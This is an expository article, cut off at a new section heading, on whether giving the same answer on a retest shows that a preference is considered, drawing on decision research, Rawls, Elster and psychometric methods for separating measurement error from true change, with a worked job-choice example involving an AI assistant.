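# Preference stability over time as a sign of considered preferences

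## What a repeated answer is supposed to show

Preference stability over time is the degree to which people give the same answer when they face the same question or choice again after a delay. The second asking is called a *retest*. Researchers in psychology, economics and marketing use retests to judge how far they can trust what people say they want. An unchanged answer is often taken as a sign that the person had thought the matter through, on the reasoning that an answer made up on the spot would probably have changed. People now also discuss their decisions with AI systems before they answer. Such a discussion may help them settle a view, or it may leave them with a view that lasts without good grounds, and a retest can give the same result in both cases.

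Suppose Ruth has two job offers. Job A, at a large firm, pays more but is an hour from her home. Job B, at a small firm ten minutes away, gives her more say over her work. At first she says she would take A. She then spends an evening discussing the choice with an AI assistant, and right afterwards she says she would take B. A month later, with both offers still open, she says B again. Perhaps the conversation made her realize how much she dislikes taking orders, and she still prefers B for that reason. Or perhaps the assistant happened to discuss B first and at length, so she chose B because it was fresh in her mind and has stuck to that answer since.

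The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it is Ruth's own evaluation, not a claim that B is the better job for everyone, and comparative because she may think poorly of both jobs and still prefer B. A *constructed preference* is one that she forms while answering the question, from whatever she has in mind at the time, rather than recalling it from memory. A *considered preference* is one that she holds after weighing the relevant facts and reasons, and would keep if she weighed them again. In *Constructing Preferences*, Hausman (2012) explains that to compare two options as wholes, a person has to identify the options and their properties, work out the consequences of each, judge how likely and how valuable those consequences are, and compare the considerations for and against them.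 He concludes that preferences, like judgments, are open to rational scrutiny and are more than matters of taste.

A constructed preference can become a considered one if Ruth later reviews the answer she improvised and finds good reasons for it. Both terms can then apply, because "constructed" describes how the answer arose and "considered" describes the support it has now. A preference can also be neither, such as a liking for large firms that she took over from her parents and has never examined.

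### Built on the spot or already there

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build their preferences when asked about them. He uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to compare this view with two others. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people have values as they have a body temperature, and report them with some bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic agrees with the third, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs and careers.

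His main evidence is the preference reversal. In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed players in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 in 12 to lose 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 in 12 to lose 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of the players who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic argues that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose, but when they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely. Economists who tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and tighter controls found the reversals again.

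The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic reports that when people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. The most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match one option to another. If job offers work in the same way, Ruth could express opposite preferences on the same afternoon, depending on whether she is asked which offer she would take or what B would have to pay to be as good as A. More generally, according to the publisher's description of *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people build preferences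 "using whatever cues are available".

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson thought that his colleagues had taken the idea of constructed preferences too far. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) set out his argument in *The Synthesis of Preference* and largely accept it. He argues that many demonstrations of construction exploit the trouble people have in judging anything in absolute terms, and that most don't check whether the effect lasts. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested". A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a disposition towards sweet things, which becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli at the first taste. Ruth's dislike of taking orders could be of that sort. She had it before anyone described job B to her, although she may work out how much salary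 she would give up to avoid taking orders only when she has to.

Kivetz and colleagues take up a formula in which Amos Tversky and Simonson had combined the two parts in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

V is the value a person puts on option x when it appears in a choice set S. The term v(x) is what the option is worth to the person whatever the other options are, g(x, S) is what it gains or loses from the set, and θ is the weight of that context. If θ is zero, Ruth has a settled value for each job and reports it. The larger θ is, the more her answer depends on which other options appear with the two jobs and, if S is read more loosely, on how someone describes them.

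It is unclear how far apart the two camps are. In *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) replied to Simonson that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction and that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear. Kivetz and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the notion, concede that it is hard at present to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference drove a given choice. The encyclopedia's account of incomplete preferences, which leave two options unranked, explains part of the difficulty. Sometimes exactly one ranking would complete them, and reflection discovers it. In other cases, several rankings would do equally well, so the one Ruth reaches depends on how she got there, or no ranking will do, because she cannot compare the options on a common basis. If she says B again in a retest, that does not show whether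 she discovered that ranking or happened to arrive at it.

According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers take the intermediate view that people construct preferences when they are new to a field and develop stable ones with experience. A first-time parent does not know whether a heavy pram is good because it is steady or bad because it is hard to steer, while a parent who has owned one knows that she wants a light one and how much the weight matters to her. Hoeffler and Ariely call this process consolidation. Here, *consolidation* has a narrower meaning: a preference becomes stable because the person has worked out what they want and why. Experience can also stabilize a preference through causes that give no reason for it, such as an arbitrary starting point, habit, or the wish to be consistent, which is called *entrenchment* here.

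### From an unchanged answer to a considered preference

The argument for stability as a marker is that constructed answers depend on passing cues, such as the order in which Ruth hears about the jobs, the wording of the question, her mood and the last thing the assistant mentioned. Most of these will be different after a month, so an answer that depended on them should change too. A considered answer depends on the salaries, the commute and what she cares about in a working day, most of which will be the same. If Ruth gives the same answer after a month, it is therefore more likely to be a considered one.

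Tying considered judgment to stability has a precedent in moral philosophy. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) sought a reasonable way to adjudicate conflicts between people's interests by collecting the considered moral judgments of competent judges and finding principles that would yield the same verdicts case by case. The sixth of his seven conditions for a considered judgment requires "that the judgment be stable". There must be evidence that competent judges have decided similar cases in the same way at other times and places, where similar cases are those with similar relevant facts and similar competing interests.

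This is a weaker precedent for the retest than it looks. Rawls wrote about moral judgments, and his first two conditions exclude any case in which the judge has to weigh one of their own interests, as Ruth does. His reason for the sixth condition is that nobody should be confident in a verdict on which competent people disagree. That reason does not apply to a choice of job. If Ruth's sister would take A, Ruth need not doubt that she herself prefers B. Only the requirement that one person answer similar cases the same way at different times carries over.

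Rawls's fourth condition separately requires a careful inquiry into the facts. He treats stability as a further requirement, not as evidence of that inquiry. The reader of a retest, by contrast, infers "she thought about it" from "she said it twice". Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, shows what follows when stability is part of the definition. Considered judgments in Rawls's sense cannot vary across judges or over time, because a judgment that varied would not be one, so Alican has to coin the term "sensible moral judgment" for a verdict that meets every condition except stability. Likewise, if considered preferences were defined as the ones that survive a retest, the retest could never be wrong. The definition given earlier avoids this, though it does contain a kind of stability, since Ruth must be such that she would keep the preference if she weighed the reasons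 again. An interviewer who rings her after a month can see whether she keeps it, but not whether she weighed any reasons.

### The inference in numbers

How much a surviving answer should count depends on how often each sort of preference survives. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a preference is considered, once it has survived a retest, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio of likelihoods:

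odds after = odds before × P(survives | considered) / P(survives | not considered)

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that half of all preferences are considered, and that 90% of considered preferences survive a retest a month later, compared with 60% of the others. The prior odds that a preference is considered are 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio for a repeated answer is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1. The repeated answer therefore raises the probability that the preference is considered from 0.50 to 0.60, a modest gain.

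In this example, a changed answer shifts the probability that a preference is considered more than a repeated answer does. Only 10% of considered preferences change, against 40% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls to 0.20. The starting share also matters. If only one preference in five were considered to begin with, a repeated answer would raise the probability from 0.20 to just 0.27.

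If everyone first talks to an assistant that doesn't improve their reasoning but makes unconsidered answers more stable, so that 90% of those survive too, the ratio becomes 1 and the probability stays at 0.50. Stability then carries no information. In a third case, the assistant brings everyone to a considered preference. The results for a thousand people in each of the three cases are as follows.

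| | Considered preferences that survive | Other preferences that survive | Share of all answers that survive | Probability that a surviving preference is considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Assistant that only entrenches | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Assistant that only consolidates | 900 of 1,000 | none left | 90% | 1.00 |

A developer who tracked only the retest rate would see it climb from 75% to 90% with either assistant, so the rate cannot measure the success of an *AI reflection aid*, a usually conversational AI system meant to help people work out what they want. The same problem arises in medicine. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean on doctors who inform patients and then leave the decision to them. If the patient's preference takes shape during the consultation, the doctor is helping to build it, and MacLean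 advises doing so consciously and without dominating the patient. A patient who gives the same answer a month later has not shown whether the doctor helped them form the preference or dominated them.

Asking more often does not necessarily help. If each retest were an independent trial, an answer that stayed the same through two retests would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and a 0.69 probability of being a considered preference. But suppose the 60% of unconsidered answers that stay the same always come from the same people, who would repeat them in any number of retests, while 10% of the remaining considered preferences change each time. After two retests, 81% of the considered preferences and 60% of the unconsidered ones would be unchanged, so the probability would be 0.57, lower than the 0.60 after one retest.

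The argument therefore depends on the 60%, which could be high for several reasons. Kivetz and colleagues point out that a person with no lasting preference may construct the same answer each time because the context is the same. In the formula, if S does not change between the two occasions, neither does V, whatever the value of θ. An interviewer who reads Ruth the same script a month later, with the salaries first and job B last, repeats many of the cues that the delay was supposed to remove. Similarly, some of the gamblers in the reversal experiments kept choosing one bet and pricing the other higher, even when this let experimenters take money from them repeatedly. Their answers were consistent within each method of asking, so a retest using either method alone would find a stable preference.

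People may also repeat an answer because their first answer influenced the later one. In some experiments, arbitrary numbers shown before a question, called anchors, continue to affect later answers. The evidence on how long constructed preferences last is mixed, as *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* notes, with some reports of effects that last for years.

### Sour grapes, and good reasons to change

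Some preferences are stable, but hardly anyone would call them considered. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, takes his example from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks little of the grapes because he is convinced he will not get them. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to what the person believes is available. He was arguing against utilitarianism. If the aim is to satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he does not want them. Elster asks why want satisfaction should be the criterion of justice when a process that preempts the choice may have shaped the wants.

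Suppose Ruth's preference formed the way the fox's did. Before the offers came, she was sure that no large firm would hire her, and over the years she came to think that work in large firms is dull. She would say so today and again in a month. Her preference can be expected to last as long as the barrier stands, or she believes it does, even though she has no reason for holding it, so stability is not sufficient to show that a preference is considered.

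A defender of the marker can accept this, because the inference was only about probabilities. Adaptive preferences belong among the 60%, and they weaken the inference little where they are rare. That reply is fair for a choice between two breakfast cereals but poor for people who have had few options for a long time, because adaptation will be common among them. Retesting them would lead us to treat as settled the wants that Elster thought we should not take at face value. A better reply is to change the available options and ask again. If a firm offer from a large company revives Ruth's interest, her old preference depended on the barrier. If it does not, the question stays open, because a habit of thought may persist after the barrier that caused it is gone.

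Slovic recommends what he calls preference management, which outwardly resembles the fox's contentment, and quotes the Talmud's answer to the question of who is rich: "One who is content with his portion." A person who decides to want less, and can say why, may end up with the same preferences as the fox and hold them just as steadily. The fox's fault lies in how it reached those preferences, not in being content. Slovic makes the same point about decision analysis in general: "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." A retest measures the outcome, so it may not distinguish this person from the fox.

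A considered preference need not be stable either. If the small firm loses its main client during the month, Ruth ought to think again, and sticking with B despite the news would be a worse sign than switching to A. Rawls requires his competent judge to be always willing to reconsider an opinion in the light of further evidence and reasons. Tastes can also change without any news. Kivetz and colleagues expect even inherent preferences to evolve slowly, through learning, experience or satiation, so a changed answer need not mean that the earlier one was improvised. And if the reasons for A and B nearly balance, it will take very little to change Ruth's preference, however carefully she has weighed them.

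People do not always waver between options they value about equally, so giving the same answer on a retest may not show a preference. In a 1975 study that Slovic describes, participants adjusted pairs of options until they judged the two equal in value, and in a later session chose between them. Their choices should have been random, but they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, which is an easy choice to justify.

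### When nothing relevant has changed

The obvious fix is to apply the marker only to periods in which the facts and the person's circumstances have stayed the same. Rawls's condition already includes this restriction in its phrase about similar cases. The restriction excludes the case of the client who left and most slow changes of taste, and it should raise the survival rate of considered preferences, say from 90% to 98%.

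In a quiet month, however, the question, the order of the options and Ruth's daily life often stay the same too, so constructed answers will also survive more often. If their survival rate rises from 60% to 80%, the ratio becomes 0.98/0.80, and the probability that a surviving preference is considered is 0.55, lower than before the restriction to quiet months. The restriction helps only if the person asking also changes things that should not matter, for example by describing B first, asking for a matching salary as well as a choice, or calling on a bad day. If that lowers the survival rate of constructed answers to 40%, a surviving preference is considered with probability 0.71, and one that changes is considered with probability 0.03. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and they leave out slips and careless answers, which also look like changes of mind. They do indicate that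 a change of answer when nothing relevant has happened is strong evidence that the preference was not considered, while the evidence from a stable answer depends on how much the irrelevant conditions varied.

Someone still has to judge which influences on an answer are relevant. Suppose Ruth had been saying A, but says B in the second interview, which falls in the week of a train strike. The interviewer could treat the change as the effect of a passing irritation, or as a sign that the strike has vividly shown her what an hour's commute is like. Slovic's review gives a reason to expect such cases everywhere, because different descriptions of a choice work partly by bringing different reasons to mind, and some of those reasons may be good ones. To sort these cases, the interviewer has to ask Ruth which considerations she would stand by, but the retest was meant to be an easier substitute for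 that inquiry.

Talking with an assistant makes the sorting even harder. In one evening, the assistant gives Ruth facts about the two firms, reasons she had overlooked, an order of topics and a set of phrases, and she takes them all away together. The argument for stability as a marker of considered preferences relied on cues being gone by the retest, but a phrase she remembers or a summary saved on her phone is still there a month later.

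## How stability is measured, and how error is separated from change

If Ruth says she prefers the small firm in one interview and the large one in the next, she may have changed her mind or misheard the question. Researchers therefore question many people, or one person many times, to estimate how much of the change in the answers is error. Their measures use only the answers, so an entrenched preference can score as high as a considered one.

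### Counting matching answers

Raw agreement is the share of people who give the same answer when asked the same question twice. If 200 people are asked twice which of two job offers they prefer, and 154 choose the same job both times, raw agreement is 77%. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) instead reports the share who change their answer, which averaged 23% over 53 surveys with two-option questions, mostly about political candidates and policies, though respondents answered the same question twice within a single survey.

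A person can lean clearly towards one answer and still contradict herself often. Suppose Ruth picks B with probability p each time, independently of what she said before. Then

P(same answer twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so she agrees with herself only 68% of the time. A person who flips a coin agrees with herself 50% of the time, so in practice the scale runs from 50% to 100%.

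Raw agreement also doesn't show how instability is distributed across people. Agreement of 77% on a two-option question could mean that everyone gives their favoured answer about 87% of the time. It could also mean that 54% of people never change their answer and the other 46% choose at random each time, since half of that 46% would match by chance.

With more than two presentations, researchers can score each person separately. *Response stability* is the share of presentations on which a person gives their own most frequent answer:

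response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer / number of presentations

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used this measure to study people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. A participant who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 scores 80%.

When a choice between two options is presented repeatedly, stability can be scored as the share of presentations that get the most frequent answer. This score can't fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half of the total, and chance raises the score further when there are few presentations. Over two presentations, someone who answers by flipping a coin gives the same answer twice half the time, scoring 100%, and otherwise scores 50%, for an average of 75%. The increase due to chance shrinks as presentations are added.

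| Presentations | Average score of a coin-flipper | Average score of someone who picks B with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 6 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |

After two presentations, the coin-flipper scores only nine points lower than a person with a clear leaning. The table also shows why scores based on different numbers of presentations are not directly comparable. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed participants each repeated pair of patients twice per session and analysed those who had completed three to five sessions, so each pair appeared six to ten times. A participant who answered at random would score about three points higher on average after three sessions than after five.

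Averaging the agreement over every possible pair of a person's answers removes this problem. If she picks A on k of n presentations, the average is

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

A coin-flipper scores 50% on average whatever n is, and the participant with 8 matching answers out of 10 scores 64%. Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. Someone who says A five times and then B five times has a response stability of 50%, the same as someone who alternates between A and B, although she probably changed her mind only once.

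### Correcting for chance

People may also match because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose 90% of the 200 people choose B in each interview. Two unrelated sets of answers with those shares would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the observed agreement is 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If the group had split evenly between the jobs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76.

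A drawback of the correction is that it treats an answer's popularity as chance. If B is plainly the better job, most people will choose it twice for good reasons, but kappa will discount their agreement. When everyone chooses B both times, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. It therefore makes sense to report raw agreement and the split between the answers alongside kappa.

Keswani and colleagues apply a similar formula to *model stability*, the extent to which decision rules fitted to a person's choices in two different sessions predict the same choices. For each session, they fit a logistic model to the participant's 60 choices. The model uses the differences between two patients to estimate the probability of choosing each. They then compare what the models from two sessions predict for 10,000 random pairs of patients. This method has an advantage over repeating questions because most of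 the pairs participants judge in each session are new, so they have no earlier answers to remember for those pairs.

Fitting a model adds error of its own, however. To measure this error, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who always followed the same rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using the other features only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of these consistent choices made the same prediction 88% to 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% to 85% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between real participants' models could therefore arise without any change in a person's decision rule.

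### Ratings and the retest correlation

When people give ratings, for instance of how much they would like job B on a scale from 0 to 10, researchers usually report the *retest correlation*:

r₁₂ = Cov(X₁, X₂) / [SD(X₁) × SD(X₂)]

X₁ and X₂ are the ratings from the first and second interviews, Cov is their covariance, and SD is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the second ratings are an exact increasing linear function of the first, and 0 if the first ratings don't help predict the second.

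A retest correlation shows whether people keep their places relative to each other, and it can be high even if everyone has moved. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, found this in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. Among 821 people who answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010, the share with hardly any confidence in banks and financial institutions rose from 15% to 23% and then to 42%. Yet the average correlation from one interview to the next, corrected for error, was 0.72, because people who had been more trusting than others mostly remained so. Likewise, if an assistant made every user rate small firms two points higher, the retest correlation would be 1, so researchers need to check the average rating as well.

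The correlation also depends on how much people's ratings differ from one another. If everyone rates job B at 7 or 8, one-point errors will change who rates it higher than whom, and the correlation will be low even though nobody's rating has moved far.

### Why three interviews are needed

Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, describe the basic difficulty with asking people twice: the two answers can differ because of measurement error or because of true change, and the comparison picks up both at once. The usual model splits each answer into two parts:

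X_t = T_t + e_t

Here X_t is the answer in interview t, T_t is the person's *true score* and e_t is the error. *Reliability*, written ρ below, is the share of the variation in the answers that is not measurement error, or Var(T)/Var(X). If s₁₂ is the correlation between the true scores in the first two interviews, then

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

A retest correlation from two interviews reflects both the reliability of the answers and any true change in preferences. A correlation of 0.60 could come from answers with a reliability of 0.60 and no true change, or from perfectly reliable answers and a good deal of change. Zaller and Feldman (1992) therefore say that it is impossible to tell systematic change from random fluctuation with two interviews. They add that panels with three and five interviews, mainly on political attitudes, suggest that almost all of the instability is random.

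The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third interview can separate the two. If reliability is the same each time, the three observed correlations are

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Every correlation compares two answers that contain error, so each includes ρ once, however far apart the interviews are. True change accumulates, so r₁₃ includes both s₁₂ and s₂₃. If people's answers in the first and third interviews correlate almost as well as those in neighbouring interviews, little has really changed and most of the instability is error. Solving the equations gives

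reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

true stability from interview 1 to interview 3 = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

If r₁₂ = 0.60, r₂₃ = 0.66 and r₁₃ = 0.55, then reliability is 0.396/0.55 = 0.72 and true stability is 0.3025/0.396 = 0.76. The raw correlation of 0.55 alone would make the preferences look much less stable than the model implies.

Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, such as age or the religion a person grew up in, but 0.66 for attitudes. About a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was therefore error. Beliefs and values were far more stable than they were reliable.

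The "true score" in these formulas is, in a narrow sense, roughly the average answer a person would give if an interviewer could ask her repeatedly under the same conditions, with no memory of the earlier times. Even someone who answers by flipping a coin has a true score, halfway between the options. If an arbitrary number that Ruth saw beforehand raises all her ratings by the same amount, that increase is part of her true score. Similarly, Smith and Stephenson refuse to define reliability as consistency because people can repeat false answers. Their own definition assumes that every question has one correct response. That is reasonable for a question about a person's age, but when Ruth forms a preference while answering, there may be no correct response.

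### When the assumptions fail

Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, sets out what the three-interview method assumes:

- Reliability is the same in every interview.
- The errors in different interviews are unrelated to each other and to the true scores.
- The first true score affects the third only through the second.
- Whatever changes the true scores between interviews is unrelated to the earlier true scores.

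When these assumptions do not hold, the results can be impossible. One question in the General Social Survey asked how much confidence people had in those running the executive branch of the federal government. A new president took over between the 2008 and 2010 interviews, and the answers from 2006 and 2010 were almost uncorrelated. Dividing by an r₁₃ near zero gave a reliability of 10.0, although reliability cannot exceed 1. Hout and Hastings suspect that the assumptions also failed, less visibly, for the questions about employment. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it in the recession was probably more likely to have one again in 2010 than someone who had no job in either earlier year, so the 2006 answers helped predict the 2010 answers even once the 2008 answers were known.

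A lasting influence of this kind makes reliability look too low and stability too high. In Long's example, the correlation is 0.65 between neighbouring interviews and 0.60 between the first and third. The formulas give a reliability of 0.70 and a true stability of 0.92 from each interview to the next. If the reliability were really 0.90, the stability would be only 0.72.

Long suggests testing for such an influence by checking whether the first answer helps predict the third once the second is taken into account. He finds that it clearly does in data on media use, and doubts the high stability that others have reported there. But measurement error alone would produce this result. The second answer measures the second true score imperfectly, so the first answer adds information about that score. In the worked example above, the standardized weight on the first answer would be (0.55 − 0.60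 × 0.66)/(1 − 0.60²) = 0.24, even though the example satisfies the assumption exactly. A fourth interview allows a better check. If the assumptions hold, r₁₃ × r₂₄ should equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, apart from sampling error.

Memory can violate the assumption that errors are unrelated across interviews. Whether it biases the estimate of true stability up or down depends on how long people remember their answers. If they remember only their previous answer, only the correlations between neighbouring interviews rise. Adding 0.08 to both in the worked example would raise the estimated reliability from 0.72 to 0.91 and lower the estimated true stability from 0.76 to 0.60. If they instead remember their first answer and keep repeating it, all three correlations rise. Adding 0.08 to each would give estimates of 0.80 for reliability and 0.79 for true stability, because repeated errors would be mistaken for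 stable preferences.

Small samples are another problem. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that reliability estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when true stability is low, and that minor violations of the assumed process of change can bias them heavily. A sampling error of 0.05 is not unusual with 200 people, and in the worked example, an r₁₃ of 0.50 instead of 0.55 would lower the estimated true stability from 0.76 to 0.63.

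### Absent attitudes or poor questions

Political scientists long disagreed about how to interpret unstable answers. In 1964 Philip Converse reported on a study that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on these questions and made up an answer for the interviewer.

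Converse tested a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. He used a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so this group's answers in 1958 and 1960 should be uncorrelated. Those who had not changed sides would include both people with fixed opinions and people who had chosen the same side twice by chance, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The observed correlations were 0.004 for those who had changed sides and 0.49 for those who had not. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had actually changed their minds.

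The fit is impressive, but it does not show that the people who changed their answers had no opinion. Suppose a question has two answers, half the population leans toward each, and everyone leans equally strongly but occasionally gives the other answer. People who change between the first two interviews are then equally likely to lean either way, so their second answer does not help predict their third, just as in Converse's random group. The two populations with 77% agreement described earlier would show the same pattern over three interviews, and 65.5% of each would give the same answer every time. They would differ only from the fourth interview, by which point 60% of the population that includes coin-flippers would have given the same answer every time, compared with 57% of the population in which everyone leans.

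Converse also found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted during the interview gave much more stable answers to the questions about it. He argued that a question could be perfectly reliable for one class of people and totally unreliable for another, so reliability depended on the respondents as well as the question.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a model that allowed for vague wording and answer categories. He applied it to Converse's study and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to that vagueness. On this reading, voters had stable attitudes that the survey measured badly. According to Long, Achen himself came in 1983 to doubt his estimates of very high stability, in view of a 1974 model that allowed errors in different interviews to be related. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, provide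 independent evidence that the form of a question matters. They estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions and found that it tended to be higher for those with more answer options.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder took a different route in 2008. Instead of correcting the answers to one question, they averaged the answers to many questions on the same broad issue, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and became more so as they included more questions. Standard measurement theory explains why. If each question has reliability ρ, the questions all measure the same thing and their errors are independent, the average of k answers has reliability

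kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If a single question has a reliability of ρ = 0.40, the average of ten such questions has a reliability of 0.87. With a true stability of 0.90, the retest correlation rises from 0.36 for a single question to 0.78 for the average, even though the respondents are no different.

This is good evidence that many of Converse's respondents had lasting political leanings, but weaker evidence that they had thought about any one policy. A person may consistently favor less government and still improvise an answer about electric power. Similarly, ten questions about independence at work could show that Ruth consistently dislikes taking orders, without showing whether she has weighed that dislike against the salary at A. Averaging also doesn't show where the error came from. In *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, Ansolabehere lists inattentive respondents,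 vague concepts and confusing wording as sources of error.

Jenke and King reject both as the main explanation. They gave some respondents four questions from a national election survey in their original wording and gave others improved versions. The improvements made no statistically significant difference to how often people changed their answers. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people respond, even when their preferences and the question stay the same. Four questions are not many, and better wording could still help a particularly poor question. But the results make it harder to blame most of the 23% on bad wording.

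How much of the change between interviews is error affects what a retest can show about considered preferences. The calculation in the previous section assumed that 90% of considered preferences and 60% of the others survive a month, and it left out slips. Suppose that one answer in ten, in either interview, is a slip to the opposite option. The share of answers that stay the same is then 76% for considered preferences and 56% for the others, and the probability that a changed answer came from a considered preference rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If changes mostly reflect error, as Achen thought, they are much weaker evidence against a considered preference than if they mostly come from people who had no preference to report.

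How stable a preference appears also depends on how researchers measure it. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of their willingness to take risks and retested 109 of them after six months. People described themselves in some measures and gambled for real money or played games of chance in others. The self-descriptions were more stable than behaviour in the tasks, and the two correlated only weakly.

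Noise explains part of such a weak correlation. If one measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, their correlation cannot exceed √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, even if they measure the same thing. But people may also work out a new strategy each time they do the tasks, while their self-descriptions draw on a settled self-image. Someone who has long thought of herself as cautious can report this again after six months without having considered any particular risk, so the more stable measure is not always the better guide to what she would choose after weighing a real decision.

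### How long to wait

Jenke and King set out three conditions for reading a change of answer as instability. Nothing relevant should have happened between the two occasions, the person should not remember the first question or her answer to it, and dropping out of the study should be unrelated to how stable a person's answers are. The first two conditions conflict. Ruth's circumstances are the same after ten minutes, but she can probably repeat what she said. If she is asked again a year later, she may have forgotten, but the small firm may also have lost a client.

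Jenke and King ask the same question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between. They cite an earlier study of 9,472 people that used this design, in which no respondent mentioned seeing a repeated question. Some may have noticed the repetition without mentioning it, but Jenke and King report that other tests of memory also suggested that people did not notice. The method suits choices between invented candidates, which people have little reason to remember. It would not work for Ruth's choice between two real job offers, because she has been thinking about it for weeks.

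Disguising repeated questions can reduce the effect of memory. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. This also varies some irrelevant cues on which a constructed preference might depend. For Ruth, an interviewer could describe new pairs of jobs with the same trade-off between salary and independence, then check whether her choices follow the same rule. If an assistant has stored her first answer and reminds her of it, waiting longer will not remove the effect of memory.

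Longer studies also lose participants. Jenke and King analyzed a 1948 panel study of voters in Elmira, with interviews a month apart. They did not want to assume that people who dropped out were like those who stayed, so they could say only that between 11% and 33% had changed their reported vote choice. Keswani and colleagues analyzed only the 404 of their 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. If less careful people were more likely to leave or fail the attention checks, the remaining group would look more stable than the people who signed up.

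A researcher can combine a short and a long interval. Suppose people rate job B twice within one session, with other questions in between, and again after a month. If nothing relevant changes during the session and people do not remember their first rating, the correlation within the session is an estimate of reliability, and

true stability over the month = correlation after a month / correlation within the session

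If ratings correlate at 0.60 after a month and 0.75 within the session, true stability is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. This method needs only two sessions and does not assume that the first true score affects the third only through the second. However, a bad mood that lasts through the first session affects both of its ratings and so is counted as part of the true score. When the mood has passed a month later, the difference will look like a change of preference. Repeating the pair of ratings on several days would show how much answers vary from day to day before any lasting change has had time to occur.

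## Why people change their answers

People may answer the same question differently on two occasions because they find the options nearly equal, answered carelessly, thought of different considerations, deliberately left the choice to chance, or changed their minds. Only some of these causes suggest that the preference was not a considered one. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies in which people chose between the same invented kidney patients many times over about two weeks. Since the patients stayed the same, new facts about them cannot explain the different answers.

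### Choosing between the same patients again

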